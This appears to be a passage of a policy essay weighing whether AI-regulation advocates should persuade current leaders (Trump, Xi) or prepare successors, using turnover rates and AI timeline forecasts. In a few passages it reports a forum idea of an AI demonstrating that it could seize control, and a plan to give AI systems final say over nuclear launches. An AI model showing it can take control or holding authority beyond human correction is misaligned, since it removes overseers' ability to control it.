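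## When persuasion on AI can pay off

Trump still has a little over two years in which he could reverse his AI policy. People who want binding rules on advanced AI have to decide how to divide their effort between him and those who might replace him.

The choice depends mainly on four quantities: the years left before the decision matters (*T*), the chance that the country changes leader in any one year (*h*), the chance that persuasion converts the incumbent (*c*), and the chance that a successor whom the advocate has prepared reverses policy (*s*).

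If the chance of a change of leader is *h* each year, the chance of at least one change over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Persuading the incumbent works with probability *c*. Preparing a successor works with probability *s* if the leader changes, and not otherwise, because a successor can do nothing before taking office. The incumbent is therefore the better target when *c* is greater than *s* multiplied by the chance of a change. If that chance is 50%, *c* has to be more than half of *s*.

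### Three years at historical rates

In the data behind the study of UN votes, democracies changed leaders in about 21% of years and other countries in about 11%. The table applies these rates to one country of each kind and assumes that the two change leaders independently.

| Years until the decision | New leader in the democracy | New leader in the non-democracy | New leaders in both |
|---|---|---|---|
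| 1 | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | 51% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 69% | 44% | 31% |
| 10 | 91% | 69% | 62% |

Suppose persuasion has a 5% chance of converting an incumbent and preparation has a 10% chance of working on a successor who takes office. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured either chance for security policy. In the democracy, a successor has a 51% chance of taking office within three years, so preparing one has a 5.1% chance of succeeding in that time, almost the same as persuading the incumbent. Over one year, the chance is only 2.1%. In the non-democracy, it takes about six years to reach 5%.

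Both chances should include only what the advocate adds. If a successor would reverse policy 15% of the time without help and 25% of the time with a good proposal to hand, preparation adds 10 percentage points. Much of the evidence that new leaders matter is about reversals that would have happened without an advocate's help. Those reversals are a reason to hope for turnover, but they don't justify spending money to prepare for it.

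New leaders also need time to reverse a policy. De Klerk told colleagues within weeks of becoming president that he would give up South Africa's bombs, but Gorbachev took more than three years to make his clearest reversals. If a new leader needs one year, they must take office in the first two of the three years. The chance of that in the democracy is 38%, compared with 51% for a new leader at any point in the three years.

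An international agreement is harder because it needs two governments. If neither wants one, and each incumbent has an independent 5% chance of converting, the chance that both convert is 1 in 400. The true odds are probably better, since an offer from one government can change minds in the other, as Reagan and Gorbachev found. The odds are much better if one government is already willing.

### The American and Chinese calendars

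Average rates are a poor guide when the dates of possible successions are known. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. The average rate would give the United States a 38% chance of a new leader within two years and 51% within three. The real chance is much lower before that date and close to 100% after it. Trump turned 80 in June 2026, and roughly 6% of American men that age die within a year. That suggests about a 12% chance of turnover before his term ends, perhaps less because presidents have excellent medical care.

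With the same invented numbers, preparing a successor is worth about 1.2% if the decision comes just before the inauguration and up to 10% if it comes well after. Trying to persuade Trump is worth 5% in both cases, as long as the policy lasts.

If Trump left office early, Vice President JD Vance would take over. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Vance's attitude to AI as remarkably consistent. In February 2025 he warned European leaders against burdensome regulation, and in September 2026 he said that AI companies' calls for government oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". So an early succession would probably change little in AI policy.

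China's next scheduled chance to change leaders is the Communist Party congress, expected in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74, according to 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). But Xi has no heir and has purged much of the party's leadership. Press Trust of India's *CCP begins key meeting setting stage for Xi’s fourth term* (2026) describes a party meeting in October as preparation for a fourth term, which would last until 2032. The average turnover rate therefore probably overstates the chance that he leaves in the next three years.

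Even if Xi did leave, an advocate could hardly have prepared his successor, because nobody knows who that would be. It would make more sense to work with people who might advise any Chinese leader, such as researchers at state institutes. Soviet specialists developed many of their ideas at such institutes under Brezhnev, long before they had a leader who would listen.

At average rates of turnover, there is a 15% chance that the United States and China will both have new leaders within three years. But the United States is almost certain to have one by then, so the actual chance is close to the chance that Xi leaves office in that time.

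### Short and long AI timelines

How many years are left depends on how fast AI develops. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, forecasts when companies will have an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

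In its next update, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. A more cautious forecaster in the group gave a 60% chance that one would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that no government slows development, so an advocate can use them to estimate how long governments have if they do nothing.

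Governments may have to make decisions about advanced AI well before it arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the group's proposal that the United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI data centres. It estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. If the two governments wanted it working by mid-2028, they would have to start between mid-2026 and mid-2027. On that schedule, Trump and Xi would make the decision. However, the cautious forecaster gives a 40% chance that an automated coder arrives after January 2030, a year into the next American president's term.

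Rufo Guerreschi, an activist who runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, hopes to change policy by persuading leaders already in office. His campaign, named after a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, tries to reach about a dozen people who could persuade Trump to seek an AI treaty with China, including Vance, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon. He thinks conditions may be better between 2025 and 2027 than at any later time he can foresee. He argues that only Trump needs persuading, because Xi has already called for global governance of AI.

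Goldfien's work somewhat supports this choice of target, because voters are more likely to accept an agreement from a hawk. But Xi has risked little by making his calls, and he may be less willing to make an agreement than they suggest. Guerreschi's coalition also concluded that most of the people around Trump are privately uneasy about a race to superintelligence, but it based this on more than 500 articles and videos, and public material is weak evidence of private views.

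An advocate who does not know which forecast to believe can still use the model. With the invented numbers, persuading Trump is worth more on average than preparing a successor only if there is at least a 57% chance that the decision comes before the inauguration.

This assumes the advocate can prepare whoever wins. Stokel-Walker profiles eight possible candidates for 2028. If each had the same chance of becoming president and the advocate prepared only one, the value of that work would fall from 10% to about 1.3%, much less than the value of working on Trump. Longer timelines therefore favour work that can reach many possible presidents, such as drafting laws, briefing both parties and training people who could serve as advisers.

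Advisers already in office are a less lasting investment, since they may leave before the president does, as Cairncross did.

Vance is unusual because he advises the present government and may lead the next one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he read *AI 2027*, so an outside argument can at least reach him. His remarks in September suggest *AI 2027* did not persuade him to support more government oversight.

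### Making a policy outlast its author

A policy won from one leader may not survive the next. Trump repealed Biden's AI order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Suppose a policy won from Trump had only an even chance of surviving his successor. Trying to persuade Trump would then be worth 2.5% instead of 5% if the decision came after his successor's inauguration, and he would be the better target only if the chance of an earlier decision were at least 66%.

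The problem is greater for policies that have to last. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A in full, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. If Trump signed such an agreement in 2028, it would have to survive at least two changes of American president, and Xi would be 87 by the end. If each new president had a 25% chance of abandoning the agreement, it would have a 56% chance of surviving two of them. Reducing that risk to 5% per president would raise the agreement's chance of survival to 90%.

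Astral Codex Ten recognises the problem and gives two examples of agreements that decayed. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them, New START, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only a few years.

The legal form probably explains part of the difference. The Senate had approved New START as a treaty, while the Iran agreement was a political commitment that Trump could abandon by himself, as he did in 2018. But presidents can abandon treaties too, as Trump did when he withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 without a vote in Congress. An agreement can also fail without a change of leader. Putin suspended New START after more than twenty years in power.

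A federal law is harder for a president to remove, because Congress would have to repeal it, though a hostile president could enforce it weakly. Persuading a president is also not enough to secure a law or treaty, because both need votes in Congress. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so a treaty with China would need Republican votes even if every Democrat were in favour.

Broad public support could also discourage a successor from dropping the policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64% of American adults held that view. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and few thought either party would handle the issue better.

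This support is broad but may not be strong. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, point out that fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue in answer to an open-ended poll question. But in another poll, which Stokel-Walker cites, 42% of registered voters said that limiting data centres was very important to them or their most important issue. People can want a rule without basing their vote on it, so for now a new president could probably stop enforcing an AI law without losing much political support.

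Physical changes can last longer than signed agreements. Having dismantled its bombs, South Africa would have had to build new ones to return to its old policy. Under Plan A, the two governments would move nearly all AI chips into data centres open to foreign inspectors. Either government could still seize the data centres on its own territory, but the other would notice quickly and could respond.

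Around 2040, once researchers were very certain that AI systems reliably shared human goals, the plan would have governments give those systems the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders would keep control of ordinary policy. This would protect the agreement from almost any future leader, but would also prevent a future leader from correcting a mistake about the AI systems.

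### Could AI make the case?

Some people hope that advanced AI will itself help convince governments. The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers what could happen once people can control very advanced AI. It describes a system explaining to the people in charge of it why they should stop others from building their own, but concedes that they might not act. It also warns that a government in charge of the system would be more likely to act, but at a higher risk of nuclear war.

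In Plan A, several "Mythos moments", or shocks like the announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, convince the American government in the late 2020s that it is losing control of events, and the president offers China an agreement. Trustworthy AI advisers come too late to win that agreement, but voters and politicians rely on them in the 2030s, and they help create the political will for large reforms.

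Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the scenario has America making only good choices. The plan therefore assumes that a president will agree and does not estimate how likely this is, so an advocate would still need a value for *c*.

Contributors to AI safety forums have suggested a more direct demonstration, in which an AI would show, without harming anyone, that it could take control. It would then explain the danger and switch itself off, leaving people to decide what to do.

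A better argument could raise *c* or *s*, but only where a leader's beliefs are the obstacle. It would not bring the next election closer or make it less embarrassing for a leader to abandon a public position. The argument also has to address the leader's main objection. Trump's main reason for refusing limits is that China would gain an advantage, so proof that inspectors could catch China cheating might do more to persuade him than another warning about AI.

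Leaders also consider who is making the argument. Vance suspects that large AI companies want rules that would shut out smaller competitors, and he would have the same reason to distrust a company's AI system if it argued for those rules. Chinese officials would have even more reason to distrust an American system.

Walsh notes in *Persuasion in International Politics* (2005) that earlier researchers expected persuasion between governments to work best when the governments share important values or are unsure what the right action is. The United States and China share few political values, but they may be unsure enough about AI for persuasion to work. It would help if each government could run the same test on its own models, because neither would have to trust the other's account of the result.

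A dramatic demonstration could affect all four quantities. It might raise both *c* and *s* by showing leaders and candidates something they had thought impossible. It might also affect *h* if voters turned against a government that ignored it, though Americans cannot vote for a new president until November 2028. But an AI capable of an alarming demonstration would probably arrive when *T* was already small, and a more convincing demonstration might leave a government even less time to act.

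Mythos was in effect an unplanned demonstration, and it led only to a voluntary order, which suggests modest expectations.

A demonstration could also backfire. A president who thinks the strongest country is the safest might see a powerful AI and want one, much as Soviet leaders wanted more missiles after the Cuban missile crisis. Showing that an AI's own makers cannot control it may be safer than showing how powerful it is, because a weapon is less attractive if its owner cannot control it.

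### Leaders who have not taken sides

The invented 5% for *c* may be too low for AI. Most of the historical evidence comes from wars and weapons programmes that leaders or their parties had defended for years, but AI became a major political issue only recently. Gorbachev and Sunak moved quickly on subjects where they had few earlier positions to defend. If *c* were 8% and *s* stayed at 10%, incumbents in an average democracy would remain the better target for almost seven years instead of three.

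This advantage may not last. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) describes Democratic contenders taking up public alarm about AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on AI in September. Stokel-Walker thinks the front-runners have already taken clearly different positions. Trump has publicly rejected strict limits so often that he no longer counts as uncommitted.

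Candidates may still be open on questions that nobody has asked them yet. Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, expects AI to be the main issue of the 2028 election but thinks the questions that will define the campaign may not have emerged yet. He is OpenAI's head of global affairs, so he has a stake in how candidates see AI, but his point is reasonable. A candidate with a firm position on data centres may have none on whether companies should let AI systems design their successors. An advocate would do best to reach that candidate before their first interview on the question.

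### Shocks that come before elections

Waiting for a successor makes less sense if a crisis is likely to come first. If the chance of an AI incident serious enough to open a policy window were 30% each year, the chance of at least one before January 2029 would be about 53%, more than four times the estimated chance that Trump leaves office early. He and his advisers would then have to respond, probably based on what they already believed.

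This is a reason to focus on the people now in office, though not necessarily to try to convert them. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. The Indian resolution on Korean prisoners and the draft test ban of 1962 both support having a plan ready. But the claim about crises is too strong, since de Klerk gave up South Africa's nuclear bombs when the danger was receding.

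The plan also has to fit the shock. The order that followed Mythos dealt with cyber abilities, not AI in general. An advocate with a single grand proposal could miss several smaller opportunities, so it may be worth drafting separate plans for a cyberattack, a loss of control and a biological threat.

### When the next leader is less receptive

A successor can also make things worse. Supporters of Biden's order lost most of what they had when the presidency changed hands in 2025. Suppose the next American president is equally likely to be either of two people. Preparation would make the first 20 points more likely to adopt binding rules. It would have no effect on the second, who would end the voluntary testing that Trump has kept. Preparation would still raise the chance of binding rules by 10 points on average, but an advocate who relied on it would face an even chance of losing the testing.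 Persuading Trump and Congress to put testing into law before he leaves office would reduce that risk.

A more receptive president might also find it harder to carry out an agreement. A Democrat may be easier to convince that the United States should accept limits alongside China, but voters and Republican senators could see the agreement as weakness. Trump would be less likely to look weak if he signed the same agreement. An advocate comparing the two should therefore estimate both how likely each is to want an agreement and how likely each is to get one through.

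Nobody can say whether China's next leader would be more or less willing than Xi to accept limits on AI. If Xi is sincere about keeping AI under human control, American negotiators have a reason to reach an agreement with him while he is in power.
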